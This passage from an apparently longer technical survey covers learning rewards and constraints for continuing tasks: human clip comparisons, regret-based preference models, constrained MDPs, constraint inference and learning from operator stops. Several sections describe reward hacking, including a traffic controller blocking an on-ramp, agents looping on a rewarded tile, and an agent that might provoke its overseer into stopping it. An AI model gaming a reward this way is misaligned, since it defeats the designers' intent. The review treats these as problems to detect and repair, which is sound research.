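The two clips usually start from different states, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the agent to a chosen state. The clips can therefore come from the ordinary operation of a machine that never resets.

To predict people's choices, the program uses the choice model introduced earlier, which is known as the Bradley-Terry model and resembles the Elo rating system in chess. With $\beta = 1$ and partial returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, it can be written as

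$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the partial returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 to 0.95. The program adjusts the network to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

where $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if they chose clip 2, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. A prediction of 0.88 for the clip that the person chose adds 0.13 to the loss, while a prediction of 0.12 adds 2.12. To stop a few slips from distorting the reward, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Besides shifting the learned reward to a mean of zero, they scaled it to a constant spread.

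Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per task to train agents in eight simulated robot tasks, and these agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, they used 5,500 comparisons. The agents learned a good deal in most of the games but never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, the one-legged robot, to do one backflip after another, a task that has no natural ending and for which no one had written a reward.

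Developers of language models then adopted the method. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, list ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the systems it helped to train. The choice model has changed little in robotics, where *SENIOR* (2025) still compares the summed rewards of two segments. Much of the theory still assumes that tasks end. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove that a learner can approach the best policy for a very general class of rewards, but each of their comparisons covers two whole episodes from the same start state.

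### What clips of equal length reveal

Comparisons of equal-length clips leave the reward offset undetermined, which is harmless when nothing terminates. They can still determine how one way of working ranks against another in the long run, even if one round of the job lasts much longer than a clip. Suppose a round takes $n$ steps and a clip lasts $L$ steps. Cut a clip starting from each of the $n$ points on the round. Each step of the round then counts $L$ times in total, so

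$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\text{clip } i) = L\,\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step of the round. Two reward functions that give every clip the same score, up to a shared constant, must therefore rank all rounds in the same order. This assumes that people judge clips by partial return and that the comparisons link the different rounds. If nobody compares clips from the northern route with clips from the southern one, and the routes share no states, the data can't show which is better.

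The learner also has to know how strongly people prefer one clip to another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an earlier study by much of the same team as Knox and colleagues, gives an example. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. A person who compares single outcomes and always answers consistently gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss. The choice model can therefore measure strength of preference only if people's answers vary.

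Longer clips help if the agent faces the gamble repeatedly. A clip with one win and one loss totals +1 with the larger prize and -1 with the smaller one, so comparing it with a clip of two safe choices distinguishes the two cases. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) make the general point in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a long stretch of behaviour mixes outcomes over time as a lottery mixes them by chance.

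Longer clips take longer to judge, however. Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip but less useful per frame. People needed a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range.

### What a clip leaves out

Suppose clip A shows a machine delivering 10 units but ending up worn, and clip B shows it delivering 8 and ending up sound. Being worn will cost 5 units of later output, so the end state of A is worth -5 and that of B is worth 0. A person who counts only what happens in the clips compares 10 with 8. A person who also counts the end states compares 5 with 8. The choice model gives

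$$\begin{aligned} \text{partial return only:} &\quad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10-8)}} \approx 0.88 \\ \text{with end states:} &\quad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(5-8)}} \approx 0.05 \end{aligned}$$

If people nearly always choose B, a program that assumes partial return must assign a higher total reward to the 8 units in B than to the 10 in A, and it may learn that slow work is good in itself.

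The shorter the clip, the more its end state matters. For the delivery robot, the differential value of working exceeds that of being stuck by about the reward from nine minutes of work. A two-second clip contains at most two seconds of work, so the difference in value between ending it working and ending it stuck is more than 250 times the most reward the robot can earn during it.

There is some evidence that people do look ahead. In the racing game Enduro, an agent scores by passing other cars, but the people who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their judgements beat one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm, because the learned reward gave it credit for progress before it had passed a car. But this also means that the network had learned a mixture of what people wanted and what they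 expected to lead to it.

### Three accounts of what people judge

Researchers have proposed three main ways to score a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ with partial return $R$. The same choice model takes any of the three scores as input.

- Partial return counts only $R$.
- Regret measures how much the clip's actions lowered the best return the agent could still have obtained. If chance plays no part, it equals $V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_T)\big)$, where $V^*$ is the best achievable value of a state. People are assumed to prefer the clip with less regret.
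- Return plus end-state value is $R + V(s_T)$, where $V$ is what the person expects to follow, rightly or wrongly.

When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The worn machine example shows how the accounts differ. In clip B, the machine is in good condition at the start and at the end. The table gives the probability that a person chooses clip A.

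| Machine at the start of clip A | Partial return | Regret | Return plus end-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (worth 0) | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Already worn (worth -5) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Wear that was there at the start does not add to clip A's regret. This matters in a continuing task, where each clip starts from whatever state the machine is in.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, the learner finds a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The best clips are exactly those with zero regret, so they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds even if people's choices contain no randomness and the learner does not know the discount factor. Partial return lacks this guarantee when choices contain no randomness,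 when runs can differ in length, or when clips last a single step and so can't reveal the discount factor. A continuing task removes only the problem of differing lengths.

Scoring a clip by regret takes extra computation because the program needs the best achievable values under its current guess at the reward, and these change whenever the guess changes. The study approximated them by working out in advance what a set of policies would encounter, which is practical in a small grid but harder in a large task.

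Marklund and Van Roy prove a different result for return plus end-state value. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, and that the person imagines every clip continuing under one fixed policy and one fixed model of the world, in which the starting point does not affect long-run averages. Then some reward and end-state value together explain the person's preferences between clips, and any reward that does so with an end-state value ranks endless futures as the person would. In the proof, the end-state value is the differential value of the imagined future. This value can be wrong about the world without making the learned reward wrong, because the learner fits it separately. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same choice model but replaces the person's estimate with the best achievable value.

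### What the human data show

The evidence from people favours preference models that count more than partial return. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, online workers learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 cells. The van earns 50 dollars at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep and pays a small cost for each move. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

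Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, the researchers found that people still tended to choose the clip with the larger gain in state value. Regret also predicted the choices slightly better than partial return. Its average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to giving the chosen clip a probability of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. When the researchers learned rewards from sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than partial return. With about 180 or more comparisons, both always did.

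The van's task ends when it reaches the destination or a sheep, so part of the advantage of regret may come from the offset problem, which a continuing task doesn't have. The game was also deterministic, so we cannot tell from the data whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their account only on simulated people. A robot had to reach the corner of a grid of 25 cells and stay there. One simulated person understood the grid, while the other wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is over twenty times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a simulated robot, although Marklund and Van Roy's program chose the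 clips at random and learned a separate reward for every cell.

They also worked out what happens if the learner assumes the wrong account. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals when the learner has unlimited data and knows how the world works.

| What people judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes return plus end-state value |
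|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Return plus end-state value | No | No | Yes |

On this analysis, adding an end-state value to the learner is the safest choice. It requires one more network and more comparisons. If people do judge by partial return, the learner can set the end-state value to zero everywhere.

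### Choosing the pairs and instructing the judges

A designer can reduce the problem by choosing which clips to compare. If both clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels out of the comparison. Marklund and Van Roy found that such pairs sped up learning, especially when end-state values were large. For the delivery robot, the program could pair clips that end at the depot with a full battery. The end states must match in everything that affects later work, including wear that the camera doesn't show.

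Pairs that start in the same state also help, for a reason specific to continuing tasks. Suppose people judge a clip by how much it improved matters, with a score of

$$R + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $\Phi$ is any fixed opinion about how good each state is. Cut clips from every point on a repeated round, as before. Each state is then the start of one clip and the end of another, so $\Phi$ cancels from the average. A learner that assumes partial return will therefore still rank the rounds correctly, even if $\Phi$ is wrong. If people ignore the start state and count only the end state, nothing cancels. But when both clips in a pair start from the same state, subtracting $\Phi(s_0)$ makes no difference to the choice, so the two ways of judging coincide. The clips must still overlap enough to link the different parts of the job.

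Another option is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen account of preference. Showing people the computed partial return or regret of each clip worked well, but it requires the reward that the designer is trying to learn. Training people to judge by one of the two also worked well in the task they trained on. When people had to apply their training to a new task in a follow-up, the effect disappeared for one account, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question took the least effort and had a significant effect in some settings. A designer of a continuing task could ask which clip leaves the machine better placed for the next hour, but would have to test whether this wording changes people's answers.

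### How errors add up around a loop

The optimal advantage of an action is 0 if the action is the best one in its state. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the return the action gives up. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. If people judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program therefore learns an estimate of the advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that if this estimate were exact, the best policies would stay the same at any discount factor. Their agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage already includes long-term consequences.

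Errors in the learned scores affect behaviour through the loop with the highest total score. In a task that can end, a loop with a positive total discourages the agent from finishing, as in Knox and Stone's maze. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has a reason to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid tasks with simulated comparisons. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

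In a continuing task with finitely many states and no chance, a fixed policy always ends up in a loop. (With chance, the long-run distribution of states takes the place of the loop, as Knox and colleagues note.) The sign of a loop no longer matters, because an offset shifts all loops equally. What matters is which loop has the highest average. Around a loop, the state values contained in the advantages cancel, which leaves

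$$\text{average learned score} = (\bar r_{\text{loop}} - \bar r^{*}) + \bar e_{\text{loop}}$$

where $\bar r^{*}$ is the best achievable average reward and $\bar e_{\text{loop}}$ is the average error per step around the loop. The agent will choose a worse loop if that loop's average error exceeds the best loop's by more than the true difference in average reward.

Errors in the learned reward matter most in short loops. Suppose the intended loop earns 1.0 per step, a worse one earns 0.9, and the network overrates a single step of the worse loop by 0.5. If that loop has ten steps, the error adds 0.05 to its average and the agent still prefers the intended loop. If it has four, the error adds 0.125 and the agent switches. Standing still is a loop of one step, so the whole error is added to its average. A much larger error on a step that the agent takes once a year would hardly change the average.

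Christiano and colleagues saw a loop of this kind in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

The designer can avoid adding up the errors by having the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state. This is the right approach if people judge by regret, and Knox and colleagues found that it outperformed further training on the scores. It can fail badly if people judge by partial return. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, staying in a good state gives a slightly negative reward, leaving it for a bad state gives zero, and every action in the bad state gives -1. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action leaves the good state to avoid the small penalty. Unless the designer is confident that people judge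 by regret, it is safer to let the agent plan ahead with the learned scores and then check which loop it settles into.

### Preferences that no reward can express

All of these methods assume that some reward function explains people's choices, but sometimes none does. This can happen, for example, when a person compares the delivery robot's three modes two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria.

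| Mode | Speed | Stability | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Z | Middle | Worst | Best |

The person prefers mode Y to mode X, Z to Y, and X to Z. No reward can match all three preferences, because they form a cycle. Majority votes among several people can produce the same pattern.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, do without a reward and work with the preferences directly. Let $M(x,y)$ be the strength of the preference for $x$ over $y$, where each is a state together with an action, and let $d_\pi(x)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on $x$ in the long run. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

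$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} d_\pi(x)\, d_{\pi'}(y)\, M(x,y) \ge 0$$

If someone compares a random moment from the optimal policy's long run with one from any other policy's, the optimal policy does at least as well on average. If the three preferences are equally strong and the robot can switch modes freely, it should spend a third of its time in each mode.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state alone can do as well as one that remembers the whole history, and that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The six earlier approaches they compare with theirs all handle only a finite number of steps. Their proofs require every fixed policy to settle into a single group of recurring states, which is stricter than the weakly communicating condition. For larger problems, they offer a neural-network version, which they tested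 on 13 tasks.

With this approach, people compare single moments and need not predict what follows, because an action's consequences affect how much time the policy spends in each situation. If fast work wears out the machine, the policy spends more of its time with a worn machine and loses comparisons at those moments. But single moments can be hard to judge. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, single frames would have required far more comparisons than clips to reach the same result.

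### Assistants that hold long conversations

A chat assistant that serves the same person for months has a continuing task, but its training has usually treated each reply as a separate problem. People compare replies to the same prompt, the program fits a reward to their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. They count a whole reply as a single action because the user responds only to the whole reply, even though the assistant writes it piece by piece. When each clip contains only one reply, it is impossible to infer from the comparisons how much later turns should count.

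Knox and colleagues suggest that this makes sense if people judge replies by regret, because their choices then already account for the effect on the rest of the conversation. The learned score is then an estimate of the advantage, and picking the highest-scoring reply each time is the right policy for the whole conversation. But this relies on the judges' foresight. A judge may prefer a confident quick fix to a clarifying question because, as with the worn machine, the clip ends before the failure. The user then returns the next day with the same fault.

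Comparing stretches of several turns shows the judge more of the consequences. Knox and colleagues note that their method extends to such stretches. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, training pipelines had not yet widely adopted multi-turn interactions. One difficulty is that the two conversations soon diverge, because the user replies differently in each. The judge has to separate the quality of the assistant's replies from luck in what the user said, which is the difference between regret and outcome-based judgments.

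The user's later messages could help estimate the end-state value. A correction or a repeated question suggests that a reply left the conversation in a poor state, while moving on to the next task suggests that it left a good one. A designer could show judges the next few turns before they compare two replies, or train a model to predict these signs directly. The signs are unreliable, though, because users may thank an assistant for a wrong answer they haven't yet checked, and a user who gives up may send no message at all.

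### Repairing a hand-written reward

Often the designer already has a reward function that is mostly right. For example, a traffic controller might be rewarded for the average speed of the cars, which is sensible except that the controller can learn to block the on-ramp to stop merging cars from slowing the others down. Learning a new reward from comparisons would discard what the designer got right.

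Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead learn a correction $g$ and add it to the hand-written reward:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with $g = 0$ and repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller, and ask which run in each pair is better.
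3. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy need not be good. It only has to supply runs that show up what is wrong with the new policy.

Many different corrections could explain the same comparisons, so the method adds two penalties to the usual loss. Let $g(\tau)$ be the total correction over run $\tau$. Call a pair "agreeing" if the hand-written reward already ranks it as the person does, and "disagreeing" otherwise. The method minimises

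$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agreeing}} \big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagreeing}} \big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

The $\lambda_1$ penalty discourages changes where the hand-written reward was right. The $\lambda_2$ penalty discourages changes to the reward of the better run in a disagreeing pair, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits hand-written rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour, which is a common problem. Both penalties fade during training, in case the hand-written reward was wrong in some other way.

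The experiments covered traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it was more stable in three of them. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the new penalties or the reference policy. But each method had only three training runs, and the comparisons came from the true reward, not from people. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every fault.

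Traffic control and insulin dosing resemble standing tasks, but these versions had fixed lengths of 300 and 5,760 steps, and each comparison covered two complete runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose complete runs partly to avoid guessing how people judge short clips. In a continuing task, the nearest equivalent is a long window, such as a whole shift. The end state still matters, but its value is fixed, while differences in the work grow with the length of the window. If the delivery robot ends a shift stuck, it loses about nine minutes of work. A route that is 5 percent better gains 24 minutes over eight hours, which outweighs that loss. In a ten-minute window, the same route would gain only half a minute, so the end state would decide the comparison.

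## Learning from constraint violations and human interventions

Many standing tasks already produce feedback without anyone comparing clips. For example, an operator presses the stop button, or a log records that a temperature went over its limit. These signals don't depend on a final outcome, so they suit a task that never ends. But they mostly show what went wrong, so the designer still needs some measure of useful work.

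### Keeping a long-run cost under a limit

A constrained Markov decision process holds both kinds of information. Each step has a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, which could be 1 for each minute the delivery robot is stuck and 0 otherwise. In the long-run form, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \ell$$

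where $J_r$ is the average reward, $J_c$ the average cost and $\ell$ the limit.

The delivery robot gets stuck with probability $p = 0.01$ in each working minute and gets free with probability 0.1 in each stuck minute, so it spends $p/(p+0.1)$, or 9.1 percent, of its time stuck. To meet a limit of 5 percent, $p$ has to fall to about 0.0053. The robot then works for an average of 190 minutes before getting stuck, instead of 100.

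Suppose it can drive fast or carefully, and that careful driving earns 10 percent less per working minute.

| Behaviour | Reward per working minute | Chance of getting stuck | Time stuck | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 9.1% | 0.909 |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.0040 | 3.8% | 0.865 |
| Fast in 21% of working minutes | 0.92 | 0.0053 | 5.0% | 0.875 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

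The third row is the best way to meet the limit. To find such a policy, algorithms usually introduce a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on the cost. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \ell\big)$$

and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, alternate this with small improvements to the policy:

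$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \beta\,(\hat J_c - \ell)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the current estimate of the average cost and $\beta$ is a step size. (Their own version requires the constrained average to be at least zero, so its signs are reversed.)

The delivery robot does best by always driving fast when the penalty is below 0.83, and by always driving carefully when it is above 0.83. A fixed penalty in the reward will therefore usually give 9.1 or 3.8 percent, and no fixed penalty makes the mixture of the two styles the only best choice. An adjustable penalty can hover around 0.83, so that the robot switches between the styles and the average percentage is near the limit.

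Xu, Ganesh and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, if the learner knows how quickly the process settles into its long-run behaviour. The best earlier rate for policies with adjustable parameters was $1/T^{1/5}$. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps at the new rate, compared with 100,000 times as many at the old one. With either rate, the agent can still exceed the cost limit during training.

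Wei, Li and Yang (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* that meeting a limit exactly takes about $1/\zeta^2$ times as many samples as nearly meeting it, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the most cautious policy meets the limit. If careful driving is the robot's most cautious option, $\zeta$ is 0.0115 and the factor is about 7,500. If the robot may also park, the factor is 400.

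The result also allows a mixture that a single robot can't use, in which the algorithm draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. A fleet that did this could be stuck 5 percent of the time on average, but every robot that drew the fast policy would be stuck 9.1 percent of the time for as long as it ran. A single robot that runs forever needs a policy that mixes the two styles as it goes.

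### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

So far we have assumed that the cost function is given. When nobody can write it down, an algorithm can infer it from demonstrations by looking for choices that would have earned a high reward but that the experts never made.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a known reward and a model of the environment that lacks the constraints. It assumes that an expert chooses a run $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the run's total reward. Forbidding a state removes every run through it, which makes the remaining runs more likely. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstrated run.

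Suppose the delivery robot has three routes, with total rewards of -2, -3 and -4. Without constraints, a human driver would choose them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If ten demonstrations all take the second route, their joint probability is less than one in a million. Forbidding the first route raises it to 4 percent, and forbidding the third as well raises it to 100 percent. The danger is that the demonstrations are always most likely under constraints that forbid everything the experts didn't do.

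Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method inferred the obstacle in the middle, but also three constraints that did not exist. In a simulated grid with fewer than ten demonstrations, a very low threshold gave a close fit but many false constraints.

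*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) handles larger problems by replacing the list of forbidden states with a neural network that scores how likely each state and action is to be allowed. The algorithm trains an agent under the current constraints, raises the network's scores for the expert's steps and lowers them for the agent's, then repeats. In one test, which resembles a continuing task, the agent is meant to sail around a track, collecting 3 points on each marked tile, but it earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The learned constraints ruled out this short loop, and the agent went around the track as the expert did.

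The method has three nested problems: finding the constraint, the multiplier and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) show in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier is often unnecessary. If the network can represent a cost $c$, it can usually also represent $\lambda c$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the algorithm can learn the product directly. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the reward $r - c$. This argument does not require the task to end.

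On five simulated robots, the full version of the simpler method earned more reward than an established method with a multiplier and mostly had fewer violations. The two methods used different learning algorithms and the results varied a lot between runs, so the experiment shows only that the simpler method is competitive.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that folding the constraint into the reward requires less data but may not keep the agent safe in a new environment. With a penalty of 1 per stuck minute, the delivery robot drives carefully, because the penalty is above the threshold of 0.83 at which it switches styles. If every parcel becomes twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 1.67, and the same penalty lets the robot drive fast. Hugessen and colleagues address this by transferring only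 the learned cost and fitting a new multiplier. If the limit is above zero, the designer also has to express it on the learned cost's scale, for example as the expert's average cost.

### Experts who sometimes break the rule

Scobee and Sastry's method and Anwar and colleagues' method both infer hard constraints, which an expert never violates. Few experts are that reliable over a long run. Even the careful driver in the table has only a 15 percent chance of working 480 minutes without getting stuck. A method that requires demonstrations free of violations could not learn from this driver that getting stuck is bad.

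Soft constraints fit such data better. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes that the expert keeps the average cost per episode under a limit. It infers the cost function by adjusting it until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. For a continuing task, the limit would naturally apply to the average cost per step instead, though a designer would have to test that version.

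Demonstrations from different jobs can help separate a rule from a habit. If only one route is ever useful, the absence of other routes from the data is little evidence that they are forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) fits a shared constraint to several tasks, each with its own known reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) handles the case where the experts' preferences are also unknown, grouping the demonstrations by apparent preference while inferring the rules that all the experts follow. For example, a courier in a hurry and one with a fragile load would drive differently, but both would avoid the same staircase.

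### An experiment without unsafe data

Most of these methods let the agent break rules during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only recordings of safe expert behaviour and a known reward. Their method, CF-KKT, creates its own examples of forbidden behaviour:

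1. Learn from the recordings how the system moves.
2. Take a short window from a recording, alter the expert's actions at random, and predict where the altered actions would lead.
3. Add up the predicted reward and an estimate of the value of the end state. Do the same for the expert's original actions.
4. If the altered actions come out ahead, treat them as probably forbidden.

A perfect expert would have taken the better path unless a constraint forbade it. The value of the end state matters for the same reason as in clip comparisons. A neural network then learns to distinguish the steps of this imagined path from the expert's real ones. An additional term encourages constraints under which the expert's actions would be optimal.

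Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT in four mazes with hidden forbidden regions, where a point with momentum had to reach a goal. They compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier constraint learner, and two imitation methods, SMODICE and IQ-Learn. These three comparison methods received extra recordings that could include violations. The researchers first measured how well each learned map of forbidden regions matched the true one, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE 0.38. IQ-Learn does not produce a map.

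A planner then used each map to steer from 20 starting points to the goal, while IQ-Learn used its own policy. The table shows the percentage of time steps spent in forbidden places, and the last column shows how often IQ-Learn reached the goal.

| Maze | True map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | IQ-Learn | Starts from which IQ-Learn reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 12.4 | 10 of 20 |
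| Wide | 3.2 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 5 of 20 |
| Disk | 0.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 of 20 |
| Zigzag | 6.0 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 8.6 | 7 of 20 |

The controller committed some violations even with the true map, because it cut across corners. CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every maze and reached the goal about as often, but in Obstacle and Wide the spread between its training runs was larger than its average violation rate. IQ-Learn rarely reached the goal in Wide, so its almost perfect safety record there is weak evidence that it is safe.

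Tasks in which five simulated robots walk or run for 1,000 steps come closer to an ongoing task. In these, CF-KKT had 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than ICSDICE. In one version of the Ant task, the robot spent 2.8 steps in forbidden places instead of 87.5, while its return fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

The method relies on the expert being nearly optimal. If a driver takes a longer route out of habit, the shorter one scores better in the model, and the algorithm may infer that the shorter route is forbidden.

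### An observer who stops the agent

People who watch a machine at work often react to a series of small faults, none of which would be serious alone. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with the Termination Markov decision process. Each state and action has a cost that the agent cannot see. The costs add up, and the chance that the observer stops the agent at step $h$ is

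$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_h - b)}}, \qquad C_h = \sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t, a_t)$$

The number $b$ measures the observer's patience. With $b = 5$ and a cost of 1 per mistake, the chance of a stop at each step is 0.7 percent before any mistakes, 12 percent after three and 50 percent after five.

To estimate the costs, the algorithm looks for the values that make the observed stops most likely. If a run stops at step $t^*$, it contributes

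$$\sum_{h < t^*} \ln(1-\rho_h) + \ln \rho_{t^*}$$

to a total that the algorithm maximises, minus a penalty on large costs. The first term means that every step without a stop is also evidence. If the observer lets something pass many times, its cost is probably low.

In the practical version, three neural networks each estimate the cost of every step, and the algorithm adds up the lowest estimate from each step. The agent receives this total as an extra input, because the same move is riskier when the observer is already annoyed. The algorithm also discounts future reward by the estimated chance of reaching it without being stopped.

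The main test was a driving game on an endless road, where the agent earned reward by overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger secretly disliked collecting coins. In the other, five people marked where they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on 512 of their stops acted as the passenger.

| Method | Reward, coin version | Reward, human version |
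|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard learning, with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Learned costs, also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Learning the costs helped in both versions. In the coin version, it raised the reward by about half over the best standard method, less than the doubling described in the paper's text. In the human version, the advantage was small unless the algorithm also subtracted the costs from the reward, but subtracting them made results worse in the coin version.

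If costs added up forever in an endless run, even a very good agent would almost certainly be stopped eventually. Tennenholtz and colleagues had the observer count only the costs of the last 30 decisions in the driving game. Performance changed little when the algorithm assumed a memory half or twice as long as the true one.

The stop also ends the task, so the reward offset becomes a problem again. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses future reward when it is stopped. If the learned reward were mostly negative, the agent would gain by provoking the observer into stopping it. When a real robot resumes work after a stop, the designer should keep counting its reward and add a separate penalty for the stop.

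### Interventions as the reward

A simpler method uses the interventions themselves as the reward. In RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, a person watches a robot and takes over when it seems to be going wrong. The robot receives -1 for the step that led to the takeover and 0 otherwise. In a continuing task, its average reward would then be minus the number of interventions per step, so the reward requires neither a goal nor an ending.

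Methods that copy a person's corrections need those corrections to be good, whereas RLIF only needs the person to recognise trouble. In experiments on simulated and real robots, its advantage over imitation was clearest when the person controlled the robot poorly. HIL-SERL, a 2024 successor, uses the corrections as extra training data but takes its reward from a classifier that detects success. This works well for assembling a part, but a task that never ends may have no success to detect.

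### Idle agents, rare labels and impatient supervisors

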